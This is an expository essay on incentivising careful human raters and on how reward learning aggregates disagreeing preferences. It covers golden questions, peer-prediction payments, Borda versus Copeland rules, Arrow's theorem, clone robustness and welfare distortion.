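A company needs something to check raters' answers against, so it can hide golden questions, which are test items with known answers, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions must meet two requirements.

The correct answer to a test question must be certain. One of their examples of an unsuitable item asks for the history of the bed and offers two long, competent answers. If careful readers split evenly on it, the company can't tell from a rater's choice whether she read the answers, and a bonus based on that choice depends on chance. A test question must also look like all the others, because a rater who can recognise the test questions will read those carefully and click through the rest.

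To find suitable items, the team ran an existing reward model over the data and picked the comparisons where its predicted preference was furthest from 50 percent. For most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded choices in more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of comparisons. The team suggests that human experts then review the candidates.

They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read nine pairs of answers to risky requests and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and participants knew they would get a bonus worth half their base pay for answering those two correctly. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention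 check in surveys. The table shows how well people did on the other seven pairs.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed one or both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, but the evidence is thin. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question out of seven, and with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The instructions may also have confused people who were paying attention. In one of the two items, following the hidden instruction meant selecting a response that explains how to humiliate an ex on social media, although the task was to pick the safer answer, so someone who read both responses closely and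 did the task as described would have failed.

The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. It only shows which questions identify careful raters. Two golden questions are very few, since a rater who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. The team recommends a few tens, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

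The two requirements conflict because the items with the most certain answers are also the easiest, so they are not quite like the others. A rater who reads only until one answer is obviously worse, and guesses whenever the choice looks hard, will do very well on golden questions and badly on the comparisons where the company most needs human judgment.

### Checking against an expert, or against the same rater

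Companies often have a senior person judge some of the comparisons again. This works well when there is a right answer. For preferences, Liu, Wang and colleagues show that *c* in the formula above becomes the average of

$$4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response, and *pₑ* is the chance that the expert does. If both are 70 percent, *c* is only 0.16. A rater who reads everything then agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who tosses a coin agrees 50 percent of the time.

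The team calculated how many comparisons an expert would have to inspect to tell careful from careless raters reasonably well. On three of four public datasets, it was 100 to 500 per rater, even if the expert knew the true share of people who preferred each response. A rater might produce a thousand comparisons a week. A company that could afford to have experts inspect several hundred of those could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

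Their alternative is the repetition test described earlier, which compares the rater only with herself. Here *c* is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that she contradicts herself when she has read the pair both times. If δ is 0.2, a careful rater matches herself 90 percent of the time. With the 70 percent figures above, the company would need about fifty times as many expert checks as repeats to measure the effort of someone who reads nine items in ten.

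That advantage depends on careful raters being consistent. People in the memory study matched their own earlier choices only 68 percent of the time. If that is typical of careful raters, the company needs about nine times as many repeats as it would if they matched 90 percent of the time. The company also risks penalising raters for laziness when they have no settled preference.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent when a question is repeated, even if the company swaps the positions of the answers. The dismissed contractors are harder still to catch. Someone who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict will be fairly consistent, and will probably also get the golden questions right, especially if a reward model picked those questions. This may be why the reviewers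 in Cox's report look at speed and wording rather than at whether the ratings seem correct, though they can't check wording when raters only click on an answer.

### Paying raters by each other's answers

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so it needs no expert, known answer or repeated item. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree. Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a woman who has lost her job. The rater prefers the consoling reply but expects 70 percent of other raters to pick the list of benefit deadlines. The rater can then expect to be paid 30 percent of the time for answering honestly and 70 percent of the time for lying. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) makes the same objection to majority voting, which it says discourages honest answers and misses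 good information held by a minority.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons that rewards agreement with one rater and penalises agreement with another. Suppose there are three replies to the woman: A lists the deadlines, B consoles her, and C suggests places to look for work. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Chloe compares C with A. Each report *s* counts as +1 if the rater prefers the first response named and −1 if not. Ana's payment is

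$$s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Chloe}}$$

Say Ana reports that A is better than B. Ben prefers C to B, and Chloe prefers A to C. Ana receives (1 × 1) − (1 × −1) = 2. If she had reported that B is better, she would have lost 2. When Ben and Chloe both choose C, or both reject it, her payment is 0 whatever she reports. She wins or loses only when their answers place C between A and B, and she wins if her report matches the order of A and B that their answers imply.

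The payment works because Ana's judgment is evidence about what the others will say. If she prefers A to B, A is probably the better answer, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose she thinks C has a 60 percent chance of beating B and a 40 percent chance of beating A. On average, she then earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 by answering honestly, loses 0.4 by lying, and earns nothing by tossing a coin.

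The reasoning requires preferences to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at a higher rate than either of those. The Bradley–Terry model always has this property. For example, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, then A beats C about 78 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also assume that all raters draw their judgments from the same distribution, and that a rater has no reason to expect one response to be better before reading them.

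Under these assumptions, they prove that truth-telling is a strict equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, each rater expects to earn less by doing anything else. If everyone else clicks at random, Ana's expected payment is zero whatever she reports, so she too has no reason to read, and universal carelessness is also an equilibrium. But honesty pays more. Among equilibria in which all raters behave the same way, only one other pays as much, and in that one everyone reports the opposite of what they think. This improves on the original form of peer prediction, in which truth-telling was an equilibrium but not necessarily the best-paid one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) had already fixed that problem by choosing the payment formula more carefully.

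The promise also leaves out effort, because the model assumes that raters have already formed a judgment. Suppose that reading a pair takes two minutes, which is worth 50 cents at $15 an hour. Since honest reading earns 0.4 units more than a coin toss, the company has to make each unit worth at least $1.25. At that rate, Ana's payment for a single comparison ranges from −$2.50 to +$2.50. Adding a fixed amount to every payment would avoid the fines, but her income would still depend heavily on luck until she had done many comparisons. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort and truthfulness together and want a payment under which uninformed answering is not an equilibrium at all. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hoped to prove has this property and two others, but they had not done so when they wrote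 the paper.

Chen and colleagues tested their payment formula on an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each of 249 people, they repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people, and calculated what the payment would have been. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. They chose a uniform group for this test: women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, most of whom had grown up in the same part of Japan. The formula still worked in further tests with looser selection. Nobody was paid, so we don't know whether the formula would make people more honest or careful.

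### How peer prediction can fail

Raters may coordinate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better-paid equilibria in which raters follow different strategies, but think these would take too much organising to arise naturally. Simpler coordination seems more worrying. Their theorem covers strategies that depend only on a rater's own judgment of the pair, but raters can also see which answer is longer. Suppose they all report the longer answer as better. If A is longer than B, and C's length is unrelated to theirs, C has a two in three chance of being longer than B and a one in three chance of being longer than A. Ana then saves the two minutes and expects 2 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.67, compared with 0.4 from honest reading.

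Raters can do this without coordinating, because each only has to guess that the others are skimming too. The same calculation applies if they all copy the verdicts of the same chatbot, provided its ranking is consistent. Shared bias does similar damage, since raters who sincerely favour confident answers will agree with each other and be paid for it. Some hidden checks against known answers would help, but combining them with peer prediction may not be wise. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) covers settings where an organiser can verify some answers, and its subtitle is *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*.

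Raters with minority preferences usually lose money by answering honestly. If Ana prefers consolation and knows that most raters rank the deadlines first and consolation last, an honest report will usually cost her 2 and a false one will usually earn her 2. Chen and colleagues give the example of early adopters, who want the newest features in a phone, and late adopters, who want something stable and cheap. They consider it reasonable to assume that raters are similar when judging the quality of a language model's outputs, but not on polarised subjects such as politics. A good deal of what people ask chatbots is about such subjects. On those questions, the payment could make a divided group of raters look united, and the developer couldn't tell from the data.

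Raters also need similar expectations about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption of a shared starting belief the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that its own method can do without the assumption if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. But diversity does little to help an honest minority under the bonus-penalty payment, which depends on raters resembling each other.

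Finally, these guarantees concern average payments, which may not be what raters care about. A rater with rent due may prefer a smaller but safer sum, and many companies pay a bonus only above some score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that either can make lying worthwhile. One of its examples is the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for agreeing on a rare answer. Suppose raters choose the first response 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Agreement on the first pays 1/0.8 = 1.25, and agreement on the second pays 1/0.2 = 5. If two honest raters agree on the first 70 percent of the time and on the second 10 percent, each averages 1.375. A rater who always reports the second response, when paired with an honest rater, averages only 1. But if the company gives a bonus only for a score of 5, an honest rater gets it 10 percent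 of the time, and one who always reports the second response gets it 20 percent of the time.

A simple remedy is to use the score to set the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. An average of 1.375 out of 5 gives a 27.5 percent chance, and an average of 1 gives 20 percent. Anyone who would rather win than not should then be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. The drawback is that pay depends mostly on luck, so a careful rater may earn less than a careless one for a long time. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the questions into groups and running a separate lottery for each. For questions with two possible answers, they also propose enforced agreement, in which the company fixes how often each answer should appear. If that number is 50 in 100 for "first" and a rater picks it 70 times, the company changes 20 of those answers, chosen at random, before scoring, so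 raters gain nothing by reporting the popular answer more often.

### Users whom nobody pays

ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer. Users often know what they wanted to ask better than a hired rater could, but nobody pays them to read both answers, and some will click on either one to get on with their work. The checks for paid raters don't help here, because a company can't insert golden questions into someone's conversation or ask them to judge the same pair again next week.

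Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose it about half the time. If η is a user's attentiveness and μ is how often a fully attentive person prefers the stronger model, then

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

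Suppose μ is 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times, and a careless one about 25 times. Someone who picked it 31 times would have an estimated attentiveness of about 0.5, although the estimate is rough with only 50 choices. The company then trains on the choices of the users who seem most attentive.

The calculation only works if the company knows μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time may be fully attentive but comparing models of similar quality (μ = 0.6), or may be reading only one pair in five when the stronger model always wins (μ = 1). Cai and Li suggest first having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. They then use a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users.

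They tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Careful choices came from a reward model and careless ones from coin tosses. They kept the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices with direct preference optimisation. Compared with training on everyone's choices, this raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by 1 to 6 percentage points across two sets of prompts and two assumptions about how attentiveness varies.

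How well filtering works depends on the gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, filtering could not tell attentive users from careless ones, and the win rate was 59 percent with or without it. With μ at 0.74 or 0.98, filtering raised the win rate to 64 percent, and perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness would have raised it to 67 percent. A very large gap makes careless users easy to spot, but the losing answers are then so poor that the model learns less from them. The gap also means deliberately giving real users a worse answer, which a company might not want to do often.

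The simulated users all share the taste of one reward model, whereas real users' tastes differ. The method will classify people as careless if they consistently pick the weaker model's answers because they like short, plain ones. It will do the same to people who mostly ask easy questions, which both models answer well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. This should help with the easy questions, but it won't help much with unusual tastes, because a company that sees only clicks can't independently check whether someone read both answers and chose the one they preferred.

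## The voting rule inside reward learning

Suppose a user pastes a short story into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. Response A says bluntly that the ending makes no sense, B makes the same point after some praise, and C only praises the story. Five raters read all three carefully and report their preferences honestly. Three like frankness and rank A first, B second and C third. The other two dislike bluntness and rank B first, C second and A third.

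A reward model gives each response one number, so one of the three must rank first. None of the five rankings is a mistake that more data would average away. The method the developer uses to choose the numbers combines these rankings into one, as a voting rule does. The table shows how often each response beats each of the others. The last column gives each response's Borda score, which here is the average of its row.

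| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. Standard reward learning also puts B first.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

The theorem concerns a single prompt and an idealised developer. She knows what share of raters prefers each response in every pair, she draws the responses for her comparisons at random, and her reward model can assign any number to each response. If the Bradley–Terry loss then has a minimum, the rewards at that minimum rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which uses an equation that goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

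Write *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) for the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*, and σ for the logistic function. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\right]$$

1. Change the score of one response *y* slightly and leave the others alone. The loss changes in proportion to the average, over randomly drawn rivals *z*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* ≻ *z*). This is the gap between how often the model predicts that *y* wins and how often it really wins.

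2. At the minimum this average gap must be zero, since otherwise a small change in the score would lower the loss. The average predicted win rate of *y* therefore equals its average real win rate, which is its Borda score.

3. Let *f*(*t*) be the average predicted win rate of a response with score *t*. This function is the same for every response, and it rises as *t* rises. Since Borda(*y*) = *f*(*r*(*y*)), a response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

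(A randomly drawn rival can be *y* itself, which counts as half a win. This pulls all Borda scores towards one half but leaves their order alone.)

For the five raters, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time, A beats C 78 percent of the time and B beats C 82 percent of the time. Each prediction is wrong by about 18 points, but the errors cancel within each response's average. For example, A's predicted win rates of 42 and 78 percent average 60 percent, the same as in the table.

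Training then amplifies B's lead. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent. At β = 5 it gives B 82 percent of the time, A 18 percent and C almost never.

### What can be said for each winner

The case for A is that choosing any other response overrides a majority that prefers A. If a developer chose B, three of the five raters could fairly ask to replace it with A. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote.

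The case for B is that no rater puts it last, while two raters put A last, below a reply that doesn't mention the story's main problem. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and polarising responses do badly under it. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness, because a distinctive reply that half the raters love and half hate can lose to one that nobody minds.

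C shouldn't win, since all five raters prefer B to it. But B wins only because C is included. Without C, A would win by three votes to two. Whether that counts against B depends on how one interprets the comparisons with C. One view is that C is irrelevant to a choice between A and B. The other is that C helps show how much raters dislike A. The two raters who preferred B to A also preferred C, which is empty praise, to A, and this suggests that they dislike A quite a lot. I find the second view more persuasive for honest raters, though the evidence is weak because a ranking doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. Counting comparisons with C also lets dishonest raters lower the score of a rival to their favorite by ranking it last.

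### Disagreement the reward model cannot see

The raters disagree because some value frankness and others value tact, but the reward model's only inputs are the story and the responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but isn't among the reward model's inputs. This includes a rater's identity, the criterion they applied, momentary slips of judgment, and the day of the week if it affects their mood. The fitted scores average over all of these by Borda score, whether the disagreement comes from carelessness or a deep difference in values.

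Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. The company asks its customers whether they want answers to mention the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of the customers are well off and would rather read something else. Answers that mention the grant then lose most comparisons, and training makes the chatbot mention it less often, even to students who can't afford university without it. A reward model with family income among its inputs could learn that the two groups want different answers.

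A developer can also create hidden context by merging datasets. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and recorded how often each scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

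| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both combines two criteria, and nobody decided how much weight each should get. On a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, the harmful answer's helpfulness outweighed its harm.

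The team trained reward models to detect such conflicts by outputting a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. The drop showed that the inputs lacked relevant information, even though nothing in the training data identified the two criteria. The team then judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. In the more successful version, this reduced the share of cases in which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4 percent, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 percent.

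These results are for reward models, and the team didn't train chatbots with them. Judging by the bottom of the range is also a voting rule, because it gives a near-veto to the criterion or group with the lowest score for a response. That is attractive when the objection is that an answer helps someone build a weapon, but less so when a few people dislike an answer about politics.

### How cleaning the labels changes the winner

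Developers who collect several judgments of each pair often keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote.

The same theorem explains why. In the table for the five raters, every 60 percent becomes 100 percent and every 40 percent becomes 0. A's average win rate is now 100 percent, B's is 50 percent and C's is 0, so A comes first. Because A now wins every recorded comparison, its score would grow without limit unless the developer added a small penalty on large scores. Rounding the percentages this way changes which answer the model learns to give, though the developer may think of it as tidying the data.

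Majority labels make sense when the question has a right answer and most of the minority misread it. On matters of taste, they discard a lot of information about what raters prefer. A 51 to 49 vote produces the same label as a 100 to 0 vote, and if two raters who find response A too blunt are outvoted, their preference has no effect on the label.

Copeland's rule can also fail to pick a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three new alternatives.

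| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though every voter has a consistent ranking. Three other voting rules each produce a different winner. C wins under Borda's rule. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority in the cycle.

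No reward model that gives each response a single score can reproduce such a circle. To match the votes exactly, the Bradley–Terry model would have to score A 0.09 above B, B 0.26 above C, and C 0.63 above A. The differences around a circle must add up to zero, but these add up to 0.98. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about single scores in general. A richer description of the responses helps a reward model tell them apart, but doesn't enable it to reproduce circular preferences with single scores.

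### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment to everyone impossible?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet a few modest conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Complete and transitive results.** The result ranks every pair of alternatives, and if it puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C.
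- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A over B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the result puts A over B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they place C.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. Under a dictatorship, one person's preference for A over B always decides how the group ranks them, whatever everyone else wants.

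As Conitzer and colleagues note, Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023. If aligning a model to everyone means giving all five raters their favourite reply with a single response, it is impossible even without Arrow's theorem, because three want A and two want B.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet all four of its conditions for every possible set of rankings, but it doesn't rule out finding a fair compromise. Borda's rule meets three of the conditions. It is not a dictatorship, and it accepts any set of rankings, always producing a consistent order because its results are numbers. It also respects unanimity. If every rater puts B over C, then any rater who puts C over some third response also puts B over it, so B's average win rate must be higher.

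Borda's rule gives up independence, so other alternatives can affect whether A or B ranks higher. With only A and B on offer, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that a rule based on rankings must give up independence if it is to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and people with vetoes.

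Another way around Arrow's theorem is to give up unrestricted domain, which works when disagreement follows a simple pattern. If the replies run from blunt to gentle, and each rater likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, majority votes can't form a cycle. The five raters fit this pattern, so majority voting gives them a consistent ranking of A, B, C. The 23 voters don't fit it, because each of A, B and C comes last for some of them, and on a line of three alternatives nobody would rank the middle one last. A developer could also leave Arrow's framework by asking how strongly people feel, choosing among responses at random, or training several models.

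So the theorem is a much weaker obstacle than it sounds, because a developer only has to decide which condition to give up, and using the standard method already settles that. Giving up the condition that Borda violates also does more harm with language models than in elections. A public process determines the candidates in an election, but in reward learning a language model generates the responses, and their mix depends largely on how the developer samples them.

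### Near-duplicate responses

The five raters show how much the mix matters. Against copies of A or B, B's win rate is 10 points lower than A's, counting a response against its own copy as half a win. Against copies of C, it is 40 points higher. If *c* is the share of C among the sampled responses, B therefore comes first only when

$$0.4\,c > 0.1\,(1-c), \quad \text{that is, when } c > 0.2$$

With one copy of each response, *c* is a third and B wins. If the language model also produces three paraphrases of A, which raters judge exactly as they judge A, C's share falls to a sixth and A wins with a Borda score of 0.533 against B's 0.517. Adding three paraphrases of B instead also makes A win, so a developer could make B lose by sampling more versions of it.

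In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this problem for near-duplicates, which are harder to remove than exact copies. They call a method robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other responses' scores. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting, with the usual penalty on large scores, is not robust.

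Their fix gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The developer then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both responses. In one illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, with responses at three corners. The response at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly. The team proves that this method is robust as long as raters judge similar responses similarly. The proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but in practice raters may see each generated response only once.

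The repair requires a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can decide which reply wins. Suppose a developer places the three replies about the short story on a line from 0 to 1. If she goes by content, A and B are close together because they make the same criticism. With A at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. C's weight is above 0.2, so B wins. If she goes by tone, B and C are close together because both are kind. With A at 0, B at 0.8 and C at 0.9, the weights are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. C's weight is now below 0.2, so A wins. Both measures protect against paraphrases, but a developer could easily pick one without noticing that she is also partly choosing between A and B.

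Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average score on the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest after the team added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same. The team built this case to show the problem and says it doesn't show how common the problem is. I expect it is fairly common, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same few answers, but nobody seems to have measured how often it changes a deployed model's output.

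### When everyone agrees and the score does not

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score. In a real reward model, the same weights score every response, so the scores can't move independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of features. It shows that this constraint can lead a model to violate even unanimity, by scoring one response above another that every annotator prefers.

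For example, suppose responses have two features, detail and politeness. Two raters care only about detail and a third cares only about politeness. They compare every pair of four responses.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.008 |
| Y | 1 | −3 | 0.47 |
| Z | 6 | −4 | 0.88 |

X is slightly more detailed and slightly more polite than W, so all three raters prefer it. But the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.05 for detail and −0.14 for politeness, so X scores lower than W.

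The negative weight on politeness comes from the other comparisons. Y and Z each beat W by two votes to one, so the best fit puts both moderately above W. A weight on detail alone can't do this well, because Z has six times as much detail as Y and would get six times the lead. Y and Z are also very impolite to a similar degree, so penalising politeness raises both by similar amounts and improves the fit. The same penalty lowers X's score by more than its extra detail raises it. Putting X above W would reduce the loss very little, because their features are almost the same, and it would worsen the fit for comparisons where the features differ more.

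Ge and colleagues use a six-response example to prove that the failure can occur with any loss function from a broad family that includes Bradley–Terry, so switching to another common loss doesn't remove it. A later paper found an incorrect value in the proof, but the error can be corrected. Majority labels don't help either, because any linear method that uses only the majority preference in each pair will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues also found a linear method that never reverses one. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. However, the method assumes that each rater's own ranking is linear in the features.

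Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their weights. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

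In these proofs, the developer first fixes the size of the model, and the mathematician then constructs data for which unanimity fails. The construction takes 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the developer saw the responses first, they could choose a model flexible enough to give each response its own score, and unanimity would hold for that set. But scores fitted separately to each rated response give no information about responses that nobody has rated.

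In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often this happens with real preferences. They used data in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They represented each statement as 768 numbers and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to 500 groups at a time. The model reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the preferences that only a majority held. Linearity doesn't explain all of the second figure, because Borda's rule overrides some majorities even when each statement can be given any score. Their own method, which directly penalises reversals, reduced the figures to 0.44 and 1.72 percent. All of these percentages were measured on the pairs used to fit the models, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements.

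Two percent is small, and five people agree unanimously far more often than five thousand would. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A reward model could then violate every principle its developer wrote down, for example by preferring a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

They also show that better data can prevent the failure in an idealised case. Each comparison has a direction, the mix of features in which the two responses differ, and a length, how far apart they are. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, although it can still override majorities. The lengths in the example above are very unequal, since X and W differ by only 0.1 on each feature while Z and W differ by 6 and 4.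 A developer can correct unequal lengths by rescaling. Covering all directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

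## What comparisons leave out, and other ways to combine them

A user asks for help with a eulogy. One reply suggests opening with a joke, and the other is plain. A developer wants to find the reply that does people more good, and asks thousands of raters to compare the two once each. The reply with the joke is picked by 54.1 percent of them. Two very different populations could produce that figure.

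| Population | Chance of picking the joke | Score difference (joke minus plain) |
|---|---|---|
| First: everyone | 54.1% | +0.16 |
| Second: 90 percent of people | 60% | +0.41 |
| Second: the other 10 percent | 1% | −4.60 |
| Second: average | 54.1% | −0.09 |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately. Someone who picks the joke 60 percent of the time values it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the plain reply. The joke raises social welfare, the average value people place on the outcome, in the first population but lowers it in the second, because a tenth of the people there strongly dislike it. The developer sees 54.1 percent in both cases, and asking more raters would not reveal the difference.

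Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens whenever the curve that turns feelings into choices isn't a straight line. On the logistic curve, a score difference of 0.41 raises a person's chance of choosing the higher-scored option from 50 to 60 percent, and a difference of 4.60 raises it to 99 percent. The second difference is about eleven times as large as the first but adds only about five times as many votes, so vote shares understate strong feelings.

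The calculation assumes that the more consistently a rater prefers one reply to another, the stronger her preference is. This is questionable, because she might reject a reply 99 times in 100 over a spelling mistake that hardly bothers her. But without this assumption, the comparisons would provide even less information about welfare.

### How much welfare a method can lose

A developer who can't find the best response may still be able to avoid very bad ones. Distortion measures how well a method does this. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the method may achieve only half the possible welfare.

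*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates the distortion of several training methods. It assumes that each person has a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in scores is γ times the difference in utility. The value of γ is the same for everyone, and the larger it is, the more reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can learn any mix of responses, so it leaves out all errors from generalising to new prompts.

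If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\gamma}}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}$$

If people choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, γ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is 43 percent of achievable welfare.

The proof uses a population much like this one. A user asks for a bread recipe, and the candidates are one gluten-free recipe and 99 ordinary ones. For the 18.7 percent of people who can't eat gluten, the gluten-free recipe has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Everyone else gets 0.1 from any ordinary recipe and 0 from the gluten-free one. At γ = 4.6, the minority picks the gluten-free recipe over an ordinary one 99 percent of the time and the majority does so 39 percent of the time, which comes to 50 percent overall. The ordinary recipes also tie with each other,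 so the comparisons can't distinguish the gluten-free recipe from the others, even though its average utility is 0.187 and each ordinary recipe's is 0.081.

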